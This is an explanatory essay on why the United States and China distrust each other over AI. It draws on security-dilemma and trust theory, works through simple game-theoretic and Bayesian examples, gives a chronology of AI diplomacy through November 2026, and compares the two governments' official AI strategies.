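# Sources of US-China distrust over artificial intelligence

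## What the distrust is and how it grew

The United States and China have the world's two strongest artificial intelligence (AI) industries, and officials and many citizens in each country doubt the other country's intentions in building its industry. They have doubts about how companies acquire the technology, how armies and police forces will use it, and whether a government that proposes safety rules is sincere.

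The two governments have talked little about AI, which is one sign of their distrust. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and then held no further AI dialogue for more than two years. Xiao Qian's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) called the gap "remarkable" given how fast the technology was moving. The gap ended in September 2026, when negotiators discussed AI during a round of trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

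### Distrust, rivalry and dislike

Distrust is the expectation that the other side will exploit restraint, break its word or hide its aims. *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, published by E-International Relations, quotes the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who similarly defines mistrust as a belief that the other side "prefers to exploit one's cooperation". Suppose the United States offered to stop training larger AI models for six months if China did the same. An American official who distrusts China would expect Chinese laboratories to carry on in secret, and that expectation would be enough to make the offer fail, whatever else the official felt about China.

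Rivalry differs from distrust, since two companies can compete for the same customers and still honour their contracts with each other. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, relied on this distinction in November 2026 when he said that an understanding with China on human control of military AI had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Surveys that ask Americans how warmly they regard China measure dislike, a feeling that is close to distrust but distinct from it.

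Two sides can disagree over an agenda without distrusting each other, either. The 2024 talks failed partly because the Americans wanted to discuss technical matters and the Chinese wanted a broader conversation, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), an article on the ChinaTechNews site.

Distrust is hard to separate from disagreement, though. Yaping Wang (2012), in *Is U.S.-China Distrust Inevitable?*, suggested that the two countries' distrust may grow out of fundamental disagreements over political institutions, values and strategic interests, with misunderstanding playing little part. If so, better communication would not remove it. Yaping Wang's paper discusses a report by Kenneth Lieberthal and Wang Jisi on what they called "strategic distrust". *Strategic Distrust in the Age of China's Rise* (2012) quotes their definition, which is roughly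 the perception that the other side will pursue its main long-term goals at the expense of your own side's core interests. This is a broader idea than Kydd's. An official could believe that China means to displace the United States over thirty years and still expect China to keep a narrow promise about nuclear weapons next year. Distrust of either kind can be correct.

The two countries may not mean the same thing by trust. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues that Western security thinking treats trust as something that rules and transparency can gradually build, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats it as a precondition for cooperation. If so, an American proposal to begin with inspections would mean asking Chinese officials to take a risk they would accept only once trust existed. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in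 Beijing, gives no cases in support, and the contrast is probably too neat, but it would explain some of the misunderstanding between the two sides.

### The vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds it. American usage has recently blurred the distinction between superintelligence and AI in general. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" for the whole technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list of results from their summit, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), still uses "AI".

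Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. Export controls require a government licence to sell or supply listed goods, software or services abroad. The United States restricts chip exports mainly to limit Chinese compute.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a competitor's model and uses the answers as training examples. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer cannot recall the model after releasing it.

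Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Software that sorts holiday photographs, for example, can with some changes pick out vehicles in satellite pictures. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of linking civilian industry and research with the needs of the armed forces.

Race framing describes AI development as a contest that either the United States or China will win. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) notes that President Donald Trump has repeatedly said the nation that leads in AI "wins". A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe, leaving both worse off. Track-two dialogues are organised talks between scholars and former officials who do not represent their governments.

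### What each side suspects

Many in Washington fear that China will steal or copy American AI and use it for military purposes and repression. Most of these fears are older than the current generation of models. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a paper from Trump's first term, describes American unease about military-civil fusion and worry that the Chinese state was perfecting ways to track its citizens' movements, messages and spending, and might sell those methods to other governments. The paper also records a grievance over a 2015 agreement between the two countries' presidents that governments should not conduct cyber-espionage for commercial gain. Reports later suggested that China had resumed such espionage. This grievance matters more than the others to distrust in the strict sense, because it bears directly on whether China would keep an agreement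 about AI.

The newer complaint is about copying by distillation. On September 8th 2026 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the National Security Agency (NSA) accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American competitors, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation was standard industry behaviour.

Many in Beijing fear that the United States uses safety and security as pretexts for holding China down. Xiao writes that Chinese observers widely see the American-led system of AI rules and alliances as a closed club, and its security language as cover for containing China's development. The American officials who built the policy have described it differently. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, says that the Biden administration used export controls to preserve American advantages while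 avoiding war, and that it sought coexistence with China, not dominance over it. That distinction may be unclear to Chinese companies that cannot buy the chips they need.

The suspicion of pretexts also extends to private Americans. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown of AI development on safety grounds. ABC News reports that he also said in the essay that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on chip sales, and that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei may well have been sincere about both safety and chips, but to Beijing his support for chip restrictions made his safety argument look like a pretext.

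Earlier in 2026, Anthropic released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a limited set of users. According to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Chinese officials at first took the alarm over Mythos for hype or an excuse to deny China access. They then began to worry that the danger was real and that Chinese networks would be exposed to tools China could not get.

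Americans worry mostly about what China would do with AI, while Chinese officials worry mostly about what Americans would withhold. Chinese officials also have some concerns about how AI is used. Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in September 2026 that "hostile forces" were spreading political rumours with AI-generated content and that "certain countries" could now mass-produce cyber weapons with American models.

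### Who acts for each side

"Washington" and "Beijing" are shorthand for groups of officials who often want different things.

In the United States, the White House sets overall policy. The Commerce Department writes and administers export controls. The Treasury has taken the lead in dealing with China. Hass and Chan note in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* that Bessent and his staff were responsible for preparing Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026. Treasury and Commerce have differed over chip restrictions, though Bessent played down their differences in November. Congress can pass limits stricter than a president wants. The intelligence agencies, most prominently the FBI and the NSA, gather the evidence behind many of the accusations and decide how much of it to publish.

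In China, the Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping stands above all the ministries. The Ministry of Commerce conducts trade talks, runs China's export controls and announces retaliation. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, supervises AI services offered to the public. The Ministry of State Security handles espionage abroad and hunts foreign spies at home. The armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, answer to the Party. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* explains that American officials have trouble working out whom to negotiate with because AI is spread over several agencies. Chinese officials also disagree among themselves. Washington had approved the sale of the H200, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, but deliveries stalled because officials in Beijing were debating whether the chips would deepen dependence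 on American technology. Lee calls the two camps "security hawks" and "development boosters".

### A short chronology

- In July 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which, as Brookings summarises it, called for China to become a global leader in AI by 2030.
- In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them.
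- In May 2024 envoys met in Geneva to discuss AI risks, a step that Spadaccini, in *Why the US and China Should Work Together on AI*, traces to a meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden the previous November.
- In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, describes as their first substantive joint statement on AI and national security.
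- In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones and unsettled American confidence in a long lead.
- In the autumn of 2025 Trump and Xi struck a trade truce in South Korea, under which, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would drop its export controls on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chip companies.
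- In May 2026 Trump visited Xi in Beijing, and the two agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, as Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, reports.
- In early September 2026 the FBI and the NSA made their accusation about Chinese laboratories.
- In late September 2026 Xi visited Washington, where the two sides agreed to establish the AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua.
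- On November 16th 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power.
- On November 19th 2026 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, after which Bessent announced the understanding on military AI, while Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentioned only a general call by Xi to keep AI under human control.

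American and Chinese accounts disagree about how the distrust began, with each presenting its own country as reacting to the other. Brookings emphasizes China's 2017 plan and cites former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice's remark that a country that announces it will surpass the United States should expect a response. Xiao begins with a decade of open scientific exchange and dates the change to when the United States began to treat AI as a matter of national security.

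### Three candidate explanations

The distrust might come from the structure of the situation, each side's conduct, or how each is portrayed to the other.

According to the structural explanation, the two countries would distrust each other whoever governed them. Each is strong enough to hurt the other, and no higher authority can enforce a bargain between them. AI adds to the problem because it is opaque and changes quickly, which, as Xiao says, makes intentions difficult to verify. Brookings expected the existing security dilemma to worsen as AI entered weapons systems. If this explanation is right, distrust should appear on both sides, survive changes of president and grow as the technology becomes more powerful, even when both governments behave well. Wang's argument about institutions and values complicates this explanation. If the distrust comes from the two political systems rather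 than from power itself, Americans should be much less wary of an equally capable democracy.

Officials on both sides prefer to explain the distrust by the other side's conduct. American officials say Chinese companies copied and spied, while Chinese officials say American governments cut off supplies and changed the rules without warning. If this explanation is right, distrust should rise after particular acts, concentrate on the subjects those acts touched, and fall if the acts stopped. The explanation also depends on the facts of individual cases, some of which are much better documented than others.

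The portrayal explanation attributes distrust mainly to how politicians, companies and journalists describe one country to the other. Leaders often have domestic reasons to promote distrust of a foreign enemy, according to *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, a study of why states with compatible aims fail to cooperate. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, argues that race framing leads policymakers to read even precautionary measures as offensive. Siegel (2026), in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*, describes how prominent Americans that year dismissed campaigns for AI regulation, and local protests against data centres, as psychological operations that China backed or at least benefited from. Siegel does not try to determine whether any of these claims were true. If portrayal drives distrust, people who see more of this material should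 be more distrustful, and changing the wording of a story in an experiment should change how much distrust its readers report.

A single event can fit all three explanations. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and people in Silicon Valley were shocked at how close it came to the best American models. A debate followed in Washington over whether Chinese firms had distilled American models, Xiao recounts. Bessent suggested sanctions, and China's commerce ministry complained of double standards and "AI hegemonism". On the structural explanation, a shrinking lead would alarm the leading country however it came about. If Moonshot did copy, the alarm was also a response to conduct. Years of being told that the two countries were in a race surely added to the shock. More useful evidence comes from cases where the explanations predict different things,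 such as a Chinese advance with no suspicion of copying, or a restriction that one government lifted without any change in how the other country's press described it.

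## Theories of why rivals distrust each other

Scholars developed the structural explanation by studying navies and nuclear missiles, long before anyone applied it to AI. Its central idea is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself can make other states less secure. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), contrasts this with the precautions people take at home, such as barring their windows, which don't threaten their neighbors. Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever British ministers intended.

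Jervis uses Rousseau's story of a stag hunt to show what can happen when nobody enforces agreements. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so their interests do not conflict, but a hunter who suspects another may leave has good reason to leave first. If he voices the suspicion, the others start to doubt him too.

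In a footnote, Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The officer who wrote it compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but never considered the case in which neither did. On that comparison, Britain should build. An official in Washington or Beijing who compares only "we lead", "they lead" and "both race" will likewise conclude that their own country should race to develop AI.

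According to Jervis, the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. When defence is easier and looks different from offence, as with fixed forts, states can protect themselves without frightening others. The severity of the dilemma also depends on who is arming. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other built more weapons. This supports Yaping Wang's view that the character of the two political systems matters, because if only power mattered, the British and French would have been nervous of each other.

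### Fear or aggression

*War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) describes two opposite ways that states can misjudge each other. In the spiral model, two states overestimate each other's hostility although they could settle their differences. Each relies on threats to stay safe, and each threat confirms the other's fears. In the deterrence model, one state really is aggressive and underestimates how hard the others will fight, perhaps because it mistook their offers of compromise for weakness. In both models, according to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, a government adopts a policy because it wrongly expects the other side to comply.

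Jervis's spiral and deterrence models lead to opposite advice. If Chinese leaders are mainly afraid, tighter American restrictions will increase the fear that drives the conduct Americans object to. If their aims are aggressive, loosening the restrictions will encourage them. Beijing faces the same choice about Washington. Jervis concluded that people who argue over the two models mostly disagree about what the other state wants, so an American hawk and an American dove could both accept the theory and still disagree about China.

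He also thought states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders know their own intentions are peaceful and assume that everyone else knows it too. In one of his examples, American troops were advancing towards the Yalu River, on China's border with Korea, when Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China would not intervene, because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. China did intervene, and American leaders took this as proof of its unremitting hostility.

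Cases like this show that the error happens, but they are weak evidence of how often. Jervis concedes that historians study conflicts more than peaceful relationships, so nobody knows how accurately friendly states read each other. The opposite error can also be disastrous. British leaders in the 1930s had learned from the First World War to worry about needless conflict, and treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

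Escalating threats can come from conflicting goals as well as from fear. The United States and Japan threatened each other more and more through the 1930s, and each misread the other, but they also wanted incompatible things. Japan was willing to risk defeat to keep its domination of China, which the United States would fight rather than accept.

### Trust as a belief about the other side

In a review of Andrew Kydd's book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Slantchev (2006) notes that most analyses of cooperation start from the prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by exploiting the other, whatever the other does. Trust matters little, because even a well-disposed partner would cheat if it could escape punishment.

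In Kydd's models, a government does not know whether its rival is a security seeker, which would return cooperation, or an expansionist, which would exploit it. Trust is the probability the government assigns to the rival being a security seeker. How much trust it needs in order to cooperate depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to restrain their most dangerous AI work or to race. Each number is the value one government places on an outcome.

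| | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other side restrains. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which requires *p* to be above 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60% will race, even though it prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and thinks the other side will probably restrain.

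If being left behind is worth −4 instead of 0, restraint is worth 8*p* − 4, and the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 86%, even though the other side has done nothing to deserve the extra suspicion. Jervis also concluded, without the algebra, that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat tonight is likely to chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions.

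The threshold in any such game is *A* / (*A* + *B*), where *A* is how much worse it is to restrain alone than to be in a mutual race, and *B* is how much better mutual restraint is than racing alone. In the first version *A* is 2 and *B* is 1, and in the second *A* rises to 6.

Beliefs also shift with events. Say that Washington begins with a 0.7 probability that Beijing is merely fearful and would restrain, which is just enough under the first set of payoffs. Beijing then moves many of its best AI researchers to a closed site. A hostile government would do this with probability 0.9 and a fearful one with probability 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the new probability that Beijing is merely fearful is

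(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.42 / 0.69 ≈ 0.61.

That is below 2/3, so Washington races, even though Beijing has shown no hostility and a fearful government would more likely than not have done the same thing. A second act of this kind would lower the figure to about 0.51. The same calculation applies if the countries are swapped, and American chip controls are a real example of an act that Beijing can read as either fearful or hostile.

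The example rests on one optimistic assumption, that a fearful government always shows restraint. It will do so only if it trusts Washington in turn. If Washington thinks a fearful Beijing would show restraint nine times in ten, the starting figure of 0.7 falls to 0.63, and cooperation fails before either side has moved any researchers.

Rivals can also come to trust each other more. Kydd argues that states can build trust through costly signals, gestures that a security seeker would risk but an expansionist would not. He used this idea to interpret Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, doubt that such gestures can work. Their critics say that peaceful states should always be able to find a signal that is convincing but not too dangerous to send. Yoder and Haynes (2020)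 tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, where players risk far less than governments do, and noted how little empirical work there was on reassurance between real states.

Finding a good signal in AI is difficult. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest sharing research on how to keep AI under control, much as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They say this would signal cooperative intentions. Sharing the research would certainly be useful, but it may be a weak signal. As they point out, no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so an expansionist government would also have reason to share it.

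### Promises about the future

Even if the United States and China each knew that the other's intentions were peaceful, some of the distrust would remain, because neither government can bind its successors. Leaders change their minds or leave office, and new opportunities appear. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, adds that a state cannot credibly guarantee its own future peacefulness. Political scientists call this the commitment problem, and it affects honest governments as much as dishonest ones. An American president could sincerely promise a pause in AI training and be succeeded by someone who thinks it was a mistake. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, but they can also reverse a policy, and few outsiders would predict the change.

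A government can try to bind itself to a promise by adding a penalty for breaking it. Making the promise public adds a small one, since breaking it would be embarrassing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that any realistic penalty of this kind could outweigh a state's concern for its survival. They put more hope in verification, which changes what each side believes without changing its incentives.

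Verification can work even when it is far from perfect. In the earlier example, Washington's belief that Beijing is fearful rather than hostile had fallen to 0.61. Suppose inspectors now visit, and a fearful government would pass with probability 0.9 and a hostile one, by hiding things, with probability 0.2. If Beijing passes, Washington's belief rises to 0.875, which is enough for restraint even when the payoff from being left behind is −4. Inspection cannot rule out a later change in intentions, but it can give warning of one. Jervis also recommended dividing one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side risks little at each step and can see whether the other has kept its word.

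Arms control agreements are rare, even though inspection seems useful. Katzke and Futerman explain this with an argument from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but whatever else they see may help their own government in a war. A state that is complying may therefore refuse inspection to protect its secrets, and the refusal will look suspicious.

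### What AI adds

Xiao describes the present situation as a structural "trust deficit". On her account, trust between states depends on institutions and the states' relative positions, not just on feelings. She observes that the two countries share many worries, including the loss of control over military AI and attacks on critical infrastructure. These worries have rarely led to practical cooperation because each government first asks whether a proposal would help the other. Similarly, both players in the game above know that mutual restraint is best, but neither trusts the other enough to choose it. Xiao offers no documented negotiation as proof, but she identifies features of AI that would make a trust deficit worse.

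One difficulty is that AI has both military and civilian uses. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe judge such technologies by how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and by how widely the technology has spread through the economy and armed forces. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widespread. Both problems apply to AI, and Katzke and Futerman, who rely on this scheme, accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail. They are more hopeful about an agreement limited to superintelligence, since building it would take enormous data centres and no part of the economy would yet depend on it. They are probably only half right, because a satellite can find a huge data centre but companies also use such centres for commercial products.

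AI is also hard to count because, as Rendall and colleagues say, it lacks the convenient units of planes and missiles, and tests of what models can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could each conclude that they were ahead and go into a crisis overconfident. Outsiders can still make fair estimates of a country's chips and electricity supply, but they have much more trouble seeing a secret improvement in algorithms that gets more out of the same chips. Katzke and Futerman concede that a superintelligence project would be harder to detect if developers could split the training between sites or do it with much less compute. Rendall and colleagues expect ordinary hardware to be enough in the long run. If so, an agreement would be easiest to verify now and would become less reliable every year.

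The speed of AI progress matters because a state with time to respond needs less trust in its rival. Jervis argued that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does before it reacts. If AI systems start to design better AI systems, a lead of a few months might become overwhelming before the other government had time to respond. Rendall and colleagues think this may already be starting in the work that coding agents do for AI companies. They also report sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Recent events can support either view. DeepSeek's R1 quickly upset American estimates of China's position, but it also showed that a country can catch up, which makes falling behind less frightening.

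Speed also leaves less time to investigate accidents. Xiao warns that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack, and that officials would have very little time to find out which it was. Alarming incidents would then occur regularly even between two governments with no hostile plans.

The belief in a decisive lead probably does more damage than any of these features, because it turns the 0 in the table into −4 or something much worse. The belief is correct only if the first superintelligence would bring a sudden jump in military power, since rivals could keep pace with gradual gains, and would also defeat nuclear deterrence, perhaps by finding hidden submarines or stopping every missile. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence. Other scholars expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

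Even if sceptics like Fearon are right, the world may not be much safer, because governments act on what they believe. Jervis recalls how Americans facing the same Soviet Union disagreed over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of the programme thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

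It is unclear how many officials today believe in a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that China does not yet appear to be racing towards it. The belief cannot explain distrust among officials who do not hold it. For instance, the American grievance over commercial cyber-espionage goes back to a 2015 agreement, when few people in government thought about superintelligence.

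### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that an American race to superintelligence is a terrible idea on its advocates' own assumptions, which the two accept for the sake of argument. These are that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know this and care most about survival.

If China believed that an American AI project would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have a reason to sabotage or bomb the data centres first. China might not attack if it had not noticed the stakes, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might keep the project secret, though this is unlikely with so much construction and so many staff. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be very close and neither side would have time to spare for safety. Chinese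 spying would erase the American lead if it succeeded, and preventing it would give China more reason to attack.

If the United States finished first in the AI race, it would own a system able to overpower the armed forces of a great power. That system would be just as dangerous to Americans if they lost control of it. The advantage would be decisive only if the system's abilities had grown extremely fast, which is when methods of control are least likely to keep up. If the system stayed under control, the few people in charge could use it to overpower Congress and the courts, even though people usually want America to win in order to protect democracy.

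Rendall and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from a slightly different list of dangers: a rival might overtake the United States, the race might cause a war, and humans might lose control. They are less confident that China would attack. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, although the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

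Other writers think a lead is safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to work on safety, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. He has a point, since a country that pauses with a rival right behind it could be overtaken. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which rational leaders would build superintelligence despite the danger. In their example, American officials believe there is a 10% chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they build it.

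Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China watches itself lose without attacking and then accepts American terms, or if the United States can disarm China with tolerable losses. The plan also needs an American government willing to give up some of its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. This objection depends on who is president, but advocates of a lead cannot choose who will be in office when that decision has to be made.

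Katzke and Futerman argue that the two countries should agree not to build superintelligence. They see the situation as a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone. By the formula above, each government would restrain if it believed there was more than a one-in-nine chance that the other would, so even weak verification would be enough.

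That result depends heavily on scoring restraint alone at 0. If a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival, restraining alone should score far worse. At −50, the threshold rises from 11% to about 86%. Katzke and Futerman could fairly reply that a mutual race probably ends in war or loss of control and should also score terribly. If it scores −49, the threshold returns to 11%. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about whether losing a race would be much worse than being in one. Anyone who thinks these outcomes are about equally bad should be willing to restrain with very little trust in the rival.

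A weaker part of the argument is the suggestion that two governments might need little verification if each could see that the other was rational. Each could know that the other was rational without knowing what it preferred. A government very confident in its engineers might rationally prefer winning to mutual restraint, and its rival could not easily tell.

### Fear and aggression look alike

Nobody has measured the probabilities in these examples, and the theory gives no way to calculate them. It explains how two frightened governments could come to treat each other as enemies, but it cannot show whether the American or Chinese government is frightened or aggressive. Looking back at the Cold War, Jervis concluded that a government's behaviour alone rarely reveals its motives, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. If behaviour did reveal motives, governments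 would presumably recognise a security dilemma when they were in one and try to deal with it.

Jervis turned to the archives to test whether the Cold War was a security dilemma. If it was, the records should show leaders who were privately afraid, regretted the hostility and would have welcomed ways to stabilise the situation, but held back for fear that the other side would take advantage. Outsiders have no comparable records of how Xi's or Trump's circle discusses AI. Jervis also noticed that calling a rivalry a security dilemma is politically attractive because it blames no one. Diplomats who want better relations have a reason to favour that explanation whether or not it is true.

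Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both states would give up expansion in exchange for safety, but shifts in power, new technology or a clash between their social systems make safety unattainable. If Wang is right about the two political systems, the United States and China may be in a similar position, though talks about AI could still reduce accidents.

Even good records can leave motives unclear. The Cuban missile crisis at first looks like a case of mutual fear, with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev trying to protect Cuba and his own country. Later research suggested that he also wanted the missiles to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, an offensive motive. But when Jervis asked why Khrushchev cared so much about Berlin, he found largely defensive reasons. Khrushchev wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany.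 Asking why Beijing wants advanced chips, or why Washington wants to withhold them, could produce the same reversals.

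## What official strategies and speeches say AI is for

Both governments have explained publicly why they want advanced AI. Officials and analysts in each country treat the other's strategies as evidence of its plans, even though a government could publish the same words whether it was frightened or aggressive. As a result, a sentence meant for domestic voters or Party members can alarm the other country.

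### Washington's race

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, also called America's AI Action Plan. Its first line says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". According to the plan, the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". In his introduction, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

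Many of the proposals were more ordinary, such as cutting regulation, training electricians to work on data centres and getting hospitals to adopt AI faster. The White House also wanted to export American AI to allies, deny advanced compute to adversaries and counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

The National Security Strategy of late 2025 was milder. It listed AI, biotechnology and quantum computing as fields in which American technology and standards should "drive the world forward". The heading of its Asia chapter put winning "the economic future" before preventing a military confrontation.

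By the autumn of 2026 the administration had a website for its AI policy, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, whose slogan about the AI race was "We intend to win it". The site repeats the Action Plan's argument about the largest AI ecosystem almost word for word, but replaces "military benefits" with "security rewards" and drops the word "dominance". Most of the programmes it lists concern scientific research, building permits, exports and schools.

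The site describes a race for "Super Intelligence", but the term's meaning is unclear. On September 29th 2026, Trump signed an order making it the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026), so agencies had to use the term before it had a legal definition. Trump's comments make it look like branding. He called it "the highly accepted new and more accurate term" and people who refused to use it "THE ENEMY!" (Talking Points Memo, *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’*). But a Chinese analyst who knows the word's older meaning and reads that America is racing for superintelligence could reasonably conclude that Washington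 wants a decisive lead.

### Beijing's plans

China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan called for the country to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and reach a "world-leading" level by 2030, when the core AI industry was to be worth more than a trillion yuan. The State Council, China's cabinet, also wanted to seize the "strategic initiative" in international competition over AI and made military-civil fusion one of the plan's main tasks.

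China's AI Plus initiative of August 2025 aims mostly to get people to use AI. Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, a post on his translation blog, calls it an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. It covers six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. These include farm machinery, care for the elderly and "intelligent teachers", but also public safety and law enforcement. The State Council's target was for AI devices and software agents to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

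The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues in this direction. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays in the Party theory journal Hongqi Wengao on what people need as AI gets stronger, quotes the plan's promise to deepen AI Plus and bring about a revolutionary leap in productivity. One contributor, Yang Jianlei, argues in Marxist terms that AI is a new "production tool" for freeing people from dull and dangerous work, not a mysterious "digital life". He warns that panic about machines replacing humans could lead to strategic misjudgement. The editors offered the essays for readers' reference, so Yang's view is respectable within the Party but not official policy.

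China also has plans for how the world should govern AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supported an international institution under the United Nations, testing based on risk, and open-source sharing. In July 2025, three days after the White House published the Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. It was founded in Shanghai in July 2026, the same month Xi opened the World AI Conference with a speech on openness, safety, exchange between civilisations and better global governance. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI, presents the organization as China's answer to calls from the Global South. Qing wants it to play an important role alongside the United Nations.

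An American official might see the new organization as China's attempt to write the rules. The Action Plan had said openly that the winner of the race would set global standards, so Washington had little basis for objecting to the same ambition in China. Each government says its own effort to shape the rules serves other countries and describes its rival's as a power grab.

### Where the contrast breaks down

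These texts partly support the view that the United States is focused on winning and China on economic gain. The White House describes a contest with a winner, while the State Council counts how many people and firms use AI. But Chinese texts also contain plenty of strategic language.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" in the essay that Cowhig translated. He quoted Xi's instruction to "firmly retain the initiative" in developing and governing AI, and recommended using the state's ability to mobilise resources nationwide. *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), an article on security in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, described AI as a key variable affecting national security. Although Yang emphasised tools, he also called the move from "following" to "leading" a problem that China had to solve.

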